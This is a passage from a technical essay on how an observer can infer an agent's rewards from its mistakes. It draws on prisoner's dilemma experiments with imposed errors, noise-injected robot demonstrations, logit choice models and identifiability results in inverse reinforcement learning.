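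A clumsier agent would be much easier to learn from. With an error rate of 10%, it would reach a state three mistakes away once in 1,000 runs. One in ten of its moves there would also be a mistake, so a single move would give odds of only 9 to 1, but two matching moves would give 81 to 1. The observer would need an extra visit or two, but visits would be a thousand times as common. An experimenter therefore has a reason to add errors instead of waiting for them.

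### Mistakes that carry over to the next move

All of these figures assume that a slip at the first state has no effect on the move at D. If a single tremble instead picks a whole plan at random, Left and Right follow equally often and the observer learns nothing. Real errors might be a mixture of the two. Suppose that half of 100 departures are isolated slips and half come from a plan picked at random. The agent then goes Left about 75 times, so the observer still gets the ranking right. Now suppose that 60 of the 100 departures come from one wrong plan, to Leave and then go Right. The agent then goes Left only about 40 times. An observer who assumes independent slips will wrongly conclude that it prefers Right, and more runs would only increase the observer's confidence in that conclusion.

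An experimenter can avoid this problem by using a random device to cause the error. The device can change one move and leave the next one alone, regardless of the stakes.

### A prisoner's dilemma with imposed errors

*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) reports an experiment of this kind with 384 people. Pairs of subjects played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, choosing in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave the partner between 3 and 8 units, depending on the version of the game. After each round the game continued with probability 7/8, so games lasted about eight rounds on average.

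In the main versions of the experiment, the computer reversed each chosen move with probability 1/8. Subjects knew this rate, and the computer told them when it had reversed their own move. They saw their partner's actual move but not the move their partner had chosen. The researchers recorded both.

If two people always cooperate and never make errors, researchers get no data on how either would respond to a defection. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that errors create more situations where players must respond to one, which makes their strategies easier to tell apart. The table shows what a player using each of four common strategies would do after different histories.

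| What the partner has done | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Tit-for-two-tats | Grim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never defected | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Defected for the first time last round | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
| Defected once, then cooperated | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |
| Defected in each of the last two rounds | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Defect |

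The four strategies look the same as long as nobody defects. A single reversed move separates tit-for-tat and Grim from the other two, but separating tit-for-two-tats from unconditional cooperation takes two defections in a row. If the partner always intends to cooperate, an error rate of 1/8 produces two consecutive reversals in about one eight-round game in ten, while an error rate of 1% would produce them in about one in 1,400.

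The researchers used each subject's last four games to estimate how common 20 different strategies were. Their method assumed that subjects also made their own mistakes when choosing a move, at a rate that did not depend on the stakes. The fitted rates for these mistakes were between about 9% and 12% in the versions with an error rate of 1/8. In the versions where cooperation could be an equilibrium, many of the common cooperative strategies were lenient, meaning they did not punish a first defection. When cooperating gave the partner four times what it cost, the estimated share of tit-for-two-tats was 20%, compared with 7% for ordinary tit-for-tat.

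The researchers also ran that version with a lower error rate and with no imposed errors at all.

| | No errors | Error rate 1/16 | Error rate 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated right after a partner's first defection | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| Returned to cooperation after punishing a partner | 19% | 47% | 32% |
| Cooperated, over all rounds | 78% | 82% | 59% |

These figures show a problem with imposing errors to learn what people would do without them. Many subjects reported that they kept cooperating after a first defection because they assumed it was a mistake. In the game without errors, subjects could not make that assumption, and they were less lenient. The difference in leniency between the game without errors and the game with an error rate of 1/8 was only marginally significant, but the difference was clear at a rate of 1/16.

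Selten's method takes the limit as errors disappear, but an observer could not have predicted behaviour in the errorless game by extrapolating from the two games with errors. Cutting the error rate from 1/8 to 1/16 raised leniency from 66% to 77%, so a straight line would predict still more leniency at zero. The actual figure was 42%. Imposed errors show how people act when they expect such errors. This matters less for a single agent at D, which doesn't have to guess anyone's intentions, but such an agent may still plan differently if it knows that its controls are unreliable.

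Knowing how subjects responded to a defection also did not show why they responded that way. Someone might cooperate again out of concern for the partner, or because cooperating is likely to earn them more in later rounds. The researchers needed more evidence because different rewards can produce the same ranking of actions, so they had subjects divide money with a stranger in a separate task and answer questions about their motives. How much people gave in that task was not correlated with their leniency, and the researchers concluded that leniency was mostly strategic. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one replication of the experiment, a successful one from 2016.

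### Noise in a supervisor's controls

Robotics researchers began imposing errors because of a practical problem. The simplest way to train a robot from demonstrations is behaviour cloning, in which a model learns to predict the action a human supervisor takes in each state. The robot makes small errors, which take it to states the supervisor never visited. It has no examples to follow there, so its errors grow. An early self-driving car trained this way drifted towards the edge of the road and could not recover.

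*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) adds random noise to the supervisor's controls during the demonstrations. The noise pushes the robot off course, and the recording includes the supervisor's correction. The amount of noise is chosen to match the errors that the trained robot is likely to make. When the supervisor chooses from a fixed list of actions, the method trains a first model and measures how often that model disagrees with the supervisor. If it disagrees on 5% of steps, the next demonstrations replace 5% of the supervisor's actions with random ones.

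Laskey and colleagues tested the method on a robot that had to reach a mustard bottle in a cupboard by pushing other items out of the way. Four people with experience in robotics each gave 10 ordinary demonstrations, then 30 more under each of three conditions. The robot succeeded 49% of the time after training on ordinary demonstrations alone, 79% after training with noise, and 72% with twice as much noise. The researchers suggest that the higher noise level may have been too much for the human supervisors. They assume in their analysis that noise doesn't affect what the supervisor intends to do, but acknowledge that this may not hold for people.

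DART disturbs a robot much as a tremble disturbs the agent in the Stay or Leave example, and in both cases the useful information comes from the correction, not the disturbance. But DART aims to copy the supervisor's actions, so it doesn't need to explain why the supervisor prefers one correction to another. It also keeps the noise small so that the robot stays close to the supervisor's usual path, which is sensible for training but produces little evidence about states several mistakes away.

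### Noise and staged failures since DART

More recent theory explains why ordinary demonstrations can be insufficient and how much noise is enough. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) studies robots and other systems with continuous movements. It starts from a theorem by Simchowitz and colleagues that, in some unstable systems, any method that learns only from undisturbed demonstrations makes errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, because the demonstrations lack the necessary information.

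Zhang and colleagues prove that adding noise to some of the demonstrations avoids the exponential growth, provided that the system is smooth and the expert can recover from small disturbances. Their procedure has three parts:

- The system carries out the expert's action plus random noise, but the recording contains only the action the expert intended.
- Some demonstrations remain free of noise, because noisy ones drift away from the expert's normal path, and a model trained only on them can inherit a lasting error.
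- The noise has a fixed size, so there is no need to retrain the model and adjust the noise between rounds as DART does.

Laskey and colleagues found that noise of a fixed size worked badly in their simulations, but they tried only one size and did not mix in clean demonstrations the way Zhang and colleagues later did. In the later simulations, simple noise matched or beat the more elaborate methods when it was large enough.

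When an agent goes Right at D once in a hundred visits, an observer of natural mistakes can only infer that the move was a slip. If a device causes the slips, recording the intended action lets the observer know which moves were slips.

The theorem applies to experts whose action depends only on the current state. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes an experiment with a scripted expert whose actions also depended on earlier events. The recorded actions partly reflected the disturbances, which could obscure what the expert was trying to do. Noise improved the robot's success rate under some settings, but results were mixed overall.

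Other researchers disturb the situation instead of the controls. In *Adversarial Data Collection* (2025), people change the scene and the instructions while an operator controls a robot. Robots trained on these demonstrations outperformed robots trained on larger conventional datasets. The disturbances are deliberate, not random, but an observer can learn just as much from them as long as they do not influence which response the operator prefers. They can also produce situations that the operator's slips would not, such as an object moving halfway through a task.

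In *EgoRecovery*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) start the demonstration with a failure they set up by hand, rather than with a mistake. They tested robots on four tabletop tasks, such as stacking cubes and inserting a brush into a cup, and measured how often the robots completed a task from a failed starting position.

| Training demonstrations | Success from a failed start |
|---|---|
| 50 ordinary robot demonstrations | 0% |
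| The same, plus 300 ordinary human demonstrations | 0% |
| 50 ordinary robot demonstrations, plus 50 robot recoveries | 52.5% |
| The same, plus 300 human recoveries, using their full method | 85% |

In the second row, seven times as many on-path demonstrations, all successful, left the success rate at zero. The test failures were of the same general type as those in the recovery demonstrations, so the results do not show that robots can recover from unfamiliar kinds of failure.

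Ge and colleagues also report that a person could record about 504 ordinary demonstrations or about 517 staged recoveries in an hour. If a person made a particular mistake in 1% of ordinary demonstrations, an hour of recording would produce about five natural recoveries from it, a hundredth of the number from staging. A failure that required three such mistakes would occur naturally about once in 2,000 hours.

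Some methods create more training data without going back to the demonstrator. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) describes one that learns the pattern of observations and actions in existing demonstrations and generates new pairs from it. Such examples may make a robot more robust, but they can't provide new evidence about what the demonstrator would prefer in a state it never visited.

### Noise in an imitator

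Another line of work used noise to learn a reward function, which is closer to the observer's problem. It began with T-REX, a method by Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. T-REX takes a set of demonstrations that someone has ranked from worst to best, and looks for a reward function that gives the better ones higher totals. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards of two demonstrations, the model's probability that B is the better one is

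exp(R(B)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

The method adjusts the reward function until these probabilities fit the rankings. A second program then learns to maximise that reward. It scored higher than the best demonstration on seven of eight Atari video games. In Breakout, for example, it averaged 221, while the best demonstration scored 32.

Rankings of poor behaviour can supply the information missing at D. If someone ranks Staying above Leaving and going Left, and ranks that above Leaving and going Right, the observer knows that Left is better than Right at D. But this information comes from the person doing the ranking, and T-REX needs such a person or a substitute.

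Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, tried to produce the rankings automatically. Their method, D-REX, has four steps:

1. Train an imitator on the demonstrations by behaviour cloning.
2. Run the imitator with different amounts of noise. On the Atari games it chose a random action 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time, with 20 runs at each level.
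3. Assume that runs with less noise are better than runs with more noise, and rank them accordingly.
4. Learn a reward function from these rankings with T-REX, and train a new player to maximise it.

D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks. On the ninth, the game Pong, it averaged −9.5, while the best demonstration scored 14. Its largest gain came from a known loophole in Q*bert that lets a player score almost without limit. To check whether D-REX had merely learned to stay alive, Brown and colleagues trained a player that received one point for every time step. D-REX did better than this player on every game except Pong.

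These results show that the learned rewards were often useful for playing the games, but the rewards reveal less about the demonstrator than they seem to. The noise is added to the imitator's actions, so the demonstrator never acts in the new states that result. All the evidence about the demonstrator is in the original recordings. The learned rewards otherwise depend on the imitator's predictions, the way the environment responds to random actions, and the assumption that more noise makes behaviour worse.

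In the Stay or Leave example, the recordings given to D-REX contain only Staying, so the imitator learns to Stay and has no data about D. Suppose it picks Left and Right equally often there. More noise produces more visits to D, so D-REX ranks both outcomes there below Staying, a ranking the observer already knew. It has no basis for ranking Left against Right, because the two are equally common at every noise level.

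The imitator might also happen to favour one action at D, since nothing in its training determines what it does there. Suppose it would go Right 80% of the time without noise. The table shows the expected outcomes of 1,000 runs at two noise levels.

| Share of random actions | Stay | Leave, then Left | Leave, then Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 875 | 34 | 91 |
| 100% | 500 | 250 | 250 |

Going Left is more strongly associated with noise than going Right, so D-REX gives Left the lower reward, even though the real agent prefers Left. The learned preference for Right comes entirely from an accident in the imitator's training.

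Brown and colleagues show that, in principle, a few rankings can remove most of the ambiguity about a reward. Their result implies that seven random comparisons can eliminate 99% of the possible rewards. But this applies to comparisons that are correct under the demonstrator's true reward, which D-REX assumes without asking the demonstrator.

More recent work has returned to errors that demonstrators make themselves. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, study recordings from several people or programs with different levels of skill, where nobody has labelled the good and bad actions. They treat each demonstrator's data as a mixture of the state-action pairs that an optimal policy would produce and those that a shared suboptimal policy would produce:

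data from demonstrator i = α_i × optimal pairs + (1 − α_i) × suboptimal pairs

The skill level α_i differs between demonstrators. A model learns to predict which demonstrator produced each state-action pair, then uses the differences between demonstrators to estimate both their skill levels and the probability that each pair is optimal. In one test, only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's data was optimal, so the method could not assume that the most common action was the intended one. Pan and colleagues need at least one answer from an expert to identify the good part of the mixture.

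This model cannot represent a good decision made after a mistake. An optimal agent in the Stay or Leave example never visits D, so the optimal part of the mixture contains no moves there. Even with unlimited data, the model would classify every move at D as suboptimal, including the 99 moves Left that show what the agent prefers.

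## How much more do errors reveal when costly ones are rarer?

If the probability of a mistake doesn't depend on how much the agent loses by it, an observer can learn only from what the agent does after a mistake. If the agent makes a mistake less often when it would lose more, the frequency of mistakes is evidence too. How often it Leaves then depends on how much it loses by Leaving, and how often it goes Right at D depends on how much worse Right is than Left. An observer who knows how mistake rates fall as losses rise can infer the losses from the rates.

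### Rankings from the order of mistakes

Myerson's condition requires the agent to take a worse action at most ε times as often as a better one, so it depends only on how the payoffs rank. Suppose D has a third option, Middle, and the agent gets 1 for Left, 0.9 for Middle and 0 for Right. An agent whose trembles ignore payoffs might go Left 98% of the time and take each of the others 1% of the time. The observer learns that Left is best, but can't tell whether the agent prefers Middle or Right. An agent that meets Myerson's condition with ε = 0.1 might, in 1,110 visits, go Left 1,000 times, Middle 100 times and Right 10 times, so the observer learns the whole ranking.

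The observer can't infer any gaps from the counts, though. The observer also can't rule out ties, because the condition doesn't limit how often the agent takes each of two equally good actions.

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, propose a smoother link between errors and payoffs. They require that every action has some chance of being chosen, that these chances change smoothly with the payoffs, that an action becomes more likely when its own payoff rises, and that better actions are more likely than worse ones. Equally good actions are therefore equally likely, so an observer with enough data can recognise a tie. Even without a formula, these conditions rule out five-sixths of all possible pairs of choice frequencies in one version of matching pennies, a game where one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. To measure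 the gap between two actions' payoffs, however, the observer needs an exact rule that connects payoffs to probabilities.

### Boltzmann choice

The most common rule is Boltzmann choice, which economists call logit choice. The agent takes action a with probability

P(a) = exp(β × Q(a)) / (sum of exp(β × Q(b)) over all available actions b)

The constant β measures how sensitive the agent is to differences in value. At β = 0 it picks at random, and as β grows it settles on the best action. If there are two actions and β = 1, the agent takes the better one 52% of the time when the gap is 0.1, 73% when it is 1 and 95% when it is 3. Rearranging the formula gives the gap at D:

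gap = log(P(Left) / P(Right)) / β

Psychologists introduced models of this kind to explain mistakes in perception. As Goeree and colleagues describe, people asked which of two lights is brighter seldom err when the difference is large, but come close to guessing when it is small. Economists derive the same formula by assuming that each option's payoff shifts by a random amount, which the agent sees and the observer doesn't, and that the agent picks the option with the highest resulting payoff. The formula follows if these shifts are independent and come from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on one side.

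Reward-learning researchers usually reach it a third way, by giving the agent a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. Kang proves that the versions with shocks and with the bonus produce identical behaviour, so no record of states and actions can distinguish them. The two versions differ in whether going Right counts as a mistake, since an agent with shocks goes Right only when Right is better for it at that moment.

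The shape of the shocks strongly affects what choice frequencies reveal. Goeree and colleagues report a result by Haile and others that a model with unrestricted shocks can fit any choice frequencies. In one of their examples, the agent chooses between payoffs of 1 and 2. The payoff of 1 gets a shock of +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 otherwise, which averages to zero, and the payoff of 2 gets no shock. The agent then picks the worse option 90% of the time. Even with bell-curve shocks, an agent can choose a poor option more often than a better one if the poor option's shocks vary much more. An observer who infers a ranking from frequencies therefore assumes that the shocks are distributed alike across options.

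The estimated gap also depends on how quickly large shocks become rare. If the agent goes Right on one visit in a thousand, the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 gives a gap of 6.9, while normally distributed shocks with the same spread give 5.6. At one visit in a million, the two estimates are 13.8 and 8.6. The estimated gap therefore depends more on the assumed formula when the mistake is rarer. Experiments are needed to determine whether people's errors follow either formula.

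### Quantal response equilibrium

In a game, the value of an action also depends on how often the other players err. McKelvey and Palfrey defined quantal response equilibrium in 1995 to account for this. Each player's choice probabilities respond to expected payoffs, and those payoffs reflect everyone's choice probabilities, errors included. Selten and Myerson focused on the limit where errors vanish, but a quantal response equilibrium describes players who keep making errors.

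In 1998 McKelvey and Palfrey extended the idea to games with a sequence of moves by applying the rule separately at each decision. The table shows the rule applied to the Tremble Game, where Smith gets the same payoff from In as from Out unless Jones mistakenly plays Down.

| β | Jones plays Down | Value of In to Smith | Smith plays In |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9% | 0.881 | 47.0% |
| 5 | 0.005% | 0.99995 | 49.99% |
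| No limit | 0% | 1 | 50% |

Selten's trembles made Smith choose Out. Here a slip lowers Jones's payoff by 2, so its probability falls much faster than Smith's sensitivity to it grows, and Smith ends up choosing between In and Out at random. An observer would see Jones move in about half of all games.

McKelvey and Palfrey proved that such limits are always sequential equilibria. The errors at any finite β supply the beliefs, and in the limit each player takes only best actions given those beliefs. The Tremble Game is an example where the limit is not a perfect equilibrium in Selten's sense.

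### Working back to the reward

For a single agent acting over time, three equations connect the reward to behaviour:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected V of the next state)

V(s) = (1/β) × log(sum of exp(β × Q(s, a)) over actions a)

P(a in s) = exp(β × (Q(s, a) − V(s)))

V(s) is the value of being in state s. It is slightly higher than the value of the best action there, because it includes the benefit of favourable shocks or, in the other version, the entropy bonus. At D with β = 1, V is log(e + 1) = 1.313, although the best payoff is only 1. Taking the logarithm of the third equation and substituting the first gives the inversion formula:

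r(s, a) = (1/β) × log P(a in s) + V(s) − γ × (expected V of the next state)

So the reward is 1/β times the logarithm of the choice probability, plus the value of the current state, minus the discounted expected value of the next state.

In the Stay or Leave example with β = 1 and γ = 1, the agent Leaves with probability 0.335 and goes Left at D with probability 0.731. The end of the episode has a value of zero. Writing V₁ for the value of the first state and V_D for the value of D, the formula gives:

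| Choice | Probability | Logarithm | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.665 | −0.408 | V₁ − 0.408 |
| Leave | 0.335 | −1.094 | V₁ − V_D − 1.094 |
| Left at D | 0.731 | −0.313 | V_D − 0.313 |
| Right at D | 0.269 | −1.313 | V_D − 1.313 |

Subtracting the last two rows gives a gap of 1, and V_D cancels out, so the observer can find the gap without knowing any payoffs. It needs V_D to find the payoffs themselves. If it knows that Staying has a payoff of 2, then V₁ is 2.408. If it also knows that Leaving has an immediate payoff of 0, then V_D is 1.313, and the payoffs at D are 1 and 0.

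When the agent was faultless, the same two facts about the first state were consistent with any pair of payoffs up to 2. Errors that depend on the stakes let us recover the ranking, the gap and the reward, which is one way a noisy agent can be more informative than a faultless one.

This result depends on how V is defined. In McKelvey and Palfrey's model for sequential games, a player looking ahead counts only the payoff it expects to receive, which at D is 0.731 × 1 = 0.731. Such an agent would Leave in 22% of runs instead of 33.5%. An observer who applied that model to an agent that Leaves in 33.5% of runs would infer the right gap between the two payoffs at D but would put the payoffs themselves at 1.58 and 0.58.

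The observer also has to know β. If it knows only the frequencies and the two payoffs at the first state, it calculates the payoffs at D as 2 − 1/β for Left and 2 − 2/β for Right. These are 1 and 0 if β is 1, but 1.8 and 1.6 if β is 5. The ranking is the same, but the gap is 1/β, so without β the observer knows the gap only in units of the agent's noise. It could find β by watching the agent choose between two options with known payoffs, if the agent is equally noisy everywhere.

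### A toll or a poor destination

Now suppose the observer doesn't know the toll for Leaving. It sees an agent with β = 1 that Leaves in 15.6% of runs and goes Left on 73.1% of its visits to D. Leaving might carry a toll of 1, with payoffs of 1 and 0 at D, or no toll, with payoffs of 0 and −1. Leaving is worth 0.313 to the agent in both cases, so its behaviour is the same. The observer can't distinguish a toll for Leaving from a lower value at D, however much data it collects.

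This is potential shaping again. Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002, for economic models, that two rewards lead to the same choice probabilities exactly when they differ by potential shaping, and Kang restates their theorem. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove the corresponding result for agents with an entropy bonus. They show that for any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, one can choose any state values V, and the inversion formula gives the only reward that produces both.

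With n states and k actions, there are n × k unknown rewards. The choice probabilities in each state add up to one, so they supply only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves one unknown per state. The Stay or Leave example has four payoffs and two independent probabilities, so the observer needed two further facts.

The ambiguity is still much smaller than for a faultless agent. Lowering both payoffs at D by 3 did not change what a faultless agent did, but it reduces how often a Boltzmann agent with β = 1 Leaves from 33.5% of runs to 2.4%, so the observer can detect the change in payoffs.

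Researchers have several ways of choosing one reward from those that remain. The simplest is to set every V to zero and use the logarithm of each choice probability as the reward, which here would give Left a reward of −0.313 and Right a reward of −1.313. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods tacitly do something similar and so treat the agent as if it never looked ahead. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) use a least-squares rule to pick a single reward, and explain that this doesn't remove the underlying ambiguity. All of these rewards reproduce the agent's behaviour in the environment where the observer recorded it, but they can predict different behaviour in other environments.

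Economists usually look for a known payoff instead. Magnac and Thesmar showed that the whole reward is identifiable if the observer knows the payoff of one action in every state, together with the discount factor and the transition probabilities. Kang calls this an anchor action and proves the result in three steps:

1. The ratios of the choice probabilities in each state give the gaps between actions.
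2. Applying the inversion formula to the anchor action leaves only the values V as unknowns, because its payoff and probability are known. These equations have exactly one solution.
3. Putting those values back into the formula gives the payoff of every other action.

A well-known study of when a bus company replaces its engines uses the cost of a new engine as the anchor. At D, an observer who knew that the reward for Right is 0 could work out that V_D is 1.313 and that the reward for Left is 1. If it also knew the reward for Staying, it could calculate how much the agent loses by Leaving.

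Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation, since any behaviour is compatible with a zero payoff for one action per state. That is enough to describe behaviour in the same environment. But if the anchor's true payoff is not zero, the observer can mistake a toll for a drawback of the destination, or the reverse, and mispredict what the agent would do if the environment changed.

### Watching agents with different patience

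A toll is due immediately, while the payoffs at D come a step later, so an impatient agent gives the toll more weight relative to those payoffs. The table compares the two explanations at β = 1, first for an agent with γ = 1 and then for one with γ = 0.5 and the same reward.

| | Toll of 1, payoffs 1 and 0 | No toll, payoffs 0 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient agent Leaves (γ = 1) | 15.6% | 15.6% |
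| Impatient agent Leaves (γ = 0.5) | 8.8% | 13.7% |
| Either agent goes Left at D | 73.1% | 73.1% |

The observer can compute the value of D from the two departure rates. Halving γ lowers the log odds of Leaving by half of V_D. In the toll case the log odds fall from −1.687 to −2.343, a difference of 0.657, so V_D is 1.313. The inversion formula then gives the payoffs at D and the toll.

Cao and colleagues tested the general idea on a randomly generated problem with ten states and five actions. They first gave their program the exact policy of one agent with a discount factor of 0.95. From six starting points, the program found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but didn't match the true reward. When they added the policy of a second agent with a discount factor of 0.25, the program consistently recovered the true reward up to a constant. The remaining errors were about ten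 times smaller and came from the numerical search.

Two discount factors aren't always enough to identify the reward. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact test for two agents in the same environment. Call two states linked if an agent in some third state can reach the first with one action and the second with another. If actions have deterministic outcomes, two discount factors identify the reward, up to a constant, exactly when chains of these links connect all the states.

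In the example, one action in the first state leads to D and another ends the episode. This links D to the end of the episode, which is why the observer could find the value of D. Nothing leads back to the first state, so it has no link to the others. Adding 5 to the payoffs of both Stay and Leave would change neither agent's behaviour, so the observer still needs to know that the payoff of Stay is 2. Cao and colleagues note that the same ambiguity affects any state to which an agent never returns.

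The condition is easier to meet for some systems with continuous movement. Cao and colleagues show that two different discount factors are enough when a single quantity responds linearly to the agent's actions and the reward is quadratic.

A deadline can reveal as much about an agent's reward as observing a second agent. With ten steps left, an agent cares about where its action leads, but on its last step it cares only about the immediate reward and any known final reward. If the reward stays the same throughout, an observer can compare the agent's choices at different distances from the deadline. Cao and colleagues prove that this identifies the reward up to a constant if the agent can reach every state after the same number of steps and its action sequences produce sufficiently varied patterns of visits. When actions have deterministic outcomes, it is enough that the agent can stay in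 its starting state and has at least one more step than it needs to reach the farthest state by the shortest route.

This comparison no longer works if the reward can change at every step. For this case, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives an algorithm that is guaranteed to find a reward that explains the behaviour with as few changes as possible. The algorithm's usefulness depends on the agent's goals being stable.

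### Watching agents in different environments

Changing where actions lead can also distinguish a toll from a poor destination. Suppose that in a second environment Leaving carries the same toll but reaches D only half the time, and otherwise ends the episode. The value of the trip again includes only half of V_D, so the departure rates are the same as the impatient agent's, 8.8% if there is a toll and 13.7% if there isn't.

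Cao and colleagues prove that two environments identify the reward up to a constant if they are "value-distinguishing", meaning that shifting value between states can't change the reward in the same way in both environments, except by adding a constant. Rolland and colleagues turn this condition into a calculation. They put the transition probabilities and discount factors for both environments into one matrix, which has 2n columns when there are n states. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when 2n − 1 of those columns are linearly independent. They also extend the test to more than two agents.

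Even when the condition holds, the estimates can be too noisy to be useful. In the toll example, watching 10,000 runs from each of two agents, with discount factors of 1 and 0.5, gives V_D with a standard error of about 0.09. If the discount factors are 1 and 0.99, the standard error is about 3.9, far larger than the difference of 1 between the two explanations. Cao and colleagues point out more generally that the calculation has to be stable against small errors, because an observer has only estimates of the choice and transition probabilities.

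Rolland and colleagues show that no number of environments is enough to identify the reward if the state includes a variable, such as the weather, that changes independently of everything else and that the agent can't influence. An agent that enjoyed rainy days would act just like one that didn't, because neither could make it rain. This ambiguity does little harm as long as the weather remains outside the agent's control. For such cases, Rolland and colleagues also work out when a reward that fits two observed agents is good enough to train an agent for a particular third environment, even though it may not be the true one.

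All of these results require the agents to share a reward and the observer to know their discount factors. If a patient worker and an impatient worker also like different things, the observer will wrongly attribute behavior caused by their different tastes to their patience. Watching one agent in two environments avoids this problem, and an experimenter who can choose the second environment can pick one that tests a particular preference.

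### How noisy the agent should be

The theorems assume that the observer knows every choice probability exactly. Unlimited data would reveal these probabilities, because a Boltzmann agent eventually takes every action, but learning them takes very long if the agent rarely errs. At β = 5, the agent in the original example Leaves with probability 0.007 and, once it has left, goes Right with about the same probability, so an observer sees it go Right about once in 22,000 runs. An observer who watches 10,000 runs has a 64% chance of never seeing it go Right, in which case the formula for the gap gives infinity.

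The next table shows how many runs it takes to estimate the gap at D with a standard error of 0.1, if the observer knows β.

| β | Runs that visit D | Visits that go Right | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 45% | 17,000 |
| 1 | 33% | 27% | 1,500 |
| 2 | 13% | 12% | 1,800 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 89,000 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.005% | 485 million |

A very noisy agent visits D often, but its choices there are nearly random. At β = 0.2 it Leaves more often than it Stays, because the model counts the shocks or entropy bonus at D as a benefit. A very precise agent has clear preferences but almost never visits D. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off between how many states an agent visits and how much each of its choices reveals.

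Inferring the ranking takes much less data than estimating the gap. At β = 5, the observer has a 95% chance of seeing at least one visit to D within about 440 runs, and the agent goes Left on more than 99% of its visits.

The observer can learn something even if the agent never visits D. Suppose an agent with β = 5 Stays in all of 10,000 runs. If its probability of Leaving were above 0.03%, there would have been at least a 95% chance of seeing a departure, so the probability is almost certainly lower. If Leaving carries no penalty, V_D is then below 0.38, and so are both payoffs at D. After a million runs without a departure, the upper bound would fall to about −0.54, whereas with a faultless agent it stayed at 2 however long the observer watched. These bounds don't show whether the agent prefers Left or Right, and they are only as reliable as the assumed formula, which the observer is applying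 to mistakes it has never seen.

### Learning about D from other states

So far the observer has treated the payoffs at D as unrelated to payoffs elsewhere. If they are related to payoffs on the agent's usual path, the observer needs to see fewer visits to D. Suppose every payoff in the example is an amount of fuel, and the observer knows how much fuel each action provides. Once it has learned from other choices how much the agent values a litre, it can calculate the payoffs at D without seeing the agent go there.

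Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study this situation in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as fuel and travel time, and the observer has to estimate the weights. They prove that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded runs, so quadrupling the number of runs halves the error. Unlike earlier guarantees for estimating the weights, theirs does not require the agent to visit all states often enough. They show that no method can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor when each action has only one possible outcome and the model is correct.

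Their result requires that any change in the feature weights change the agent's behaviour, rather than requiring coverage of states. The size of that change matters too, because their error measure gives less importance to weights with little influence on behaviour. If a feature occurs only at D, which the agent rarely visits, its weight can be badly wrong while the overall error is small. In the table above, the error falls at the same rate for β = 1 and β = 5, but at β = 5 the observer needs about 59 times as many runs to reach the same precision.

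Tran and colleagues instead combine data from many agents in the same environment. The agents may want different things, as when commuters differ in how much they care about speed, cost and crowding. The method assumes that a few shared patterns explain how the agents' choice probabilities vary, and that each agent has its own weight on each pattern. An agent then doesn't have to visit every state, as long as others do.

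Suppose a single pattern holds among agents that visit both D and a crossroads on the usual route, with the log odds of going Left always twice as large at the crossroads as at D. A new agent goes Left at the crossroads 88% of the time, so its log odds there are 2. The observer would predict log odds of 1 at D, which means going Left 73% of the time, even though this agent has never been there.

In their experiments, Tran and colleagues recovered rewards in states that an individual agent hadn't visited, and their predictions for changed environments led to smaller losses than those of competing methods. The method requires the agents that visit a state to display, between them, all the shared patterns there, so pooling reveals nothing about a state that every agent avoids. It also requires the agents that avoid D to follow the same patterns as those that visit it. Researchers can check the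 patterns against observed choices, but an agent that never visits D makes no choices there to check. If some agents avoid D because of a dislike that affects none of their other choices, the method will attribute to them the preferences of agents that don't share it.

Pooling doesn't remove the ambiguity from potential shaping either. Tran and colleagues assume the observer knows a weighted average of the payoffs in each state, which serves the same purpose as an anchor action. At D, an equally weighted average of 0.5 and a gap of 1 would give payoffs of 1 and 0.

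## Does an agent that is still learning reveal more than one that has finished?

The agents discussed so far already knew what their options were worth, and they left their usual path only because of a slip or a passing shock. A beginner has to learn what its options are worth by trying them, so it deliberately enters situations it will later avoid. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) gives the example of a driver learning a new circuit, who gets into dangerous situations that an expert's driving would never show.

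The choices of an agent that is still learning reflect its ignorance as well as its preferences, so it may visit D without liking it. To infer anything about rewards from such visits, an observer has to know something about how the agent learns.

### Bandits and regret

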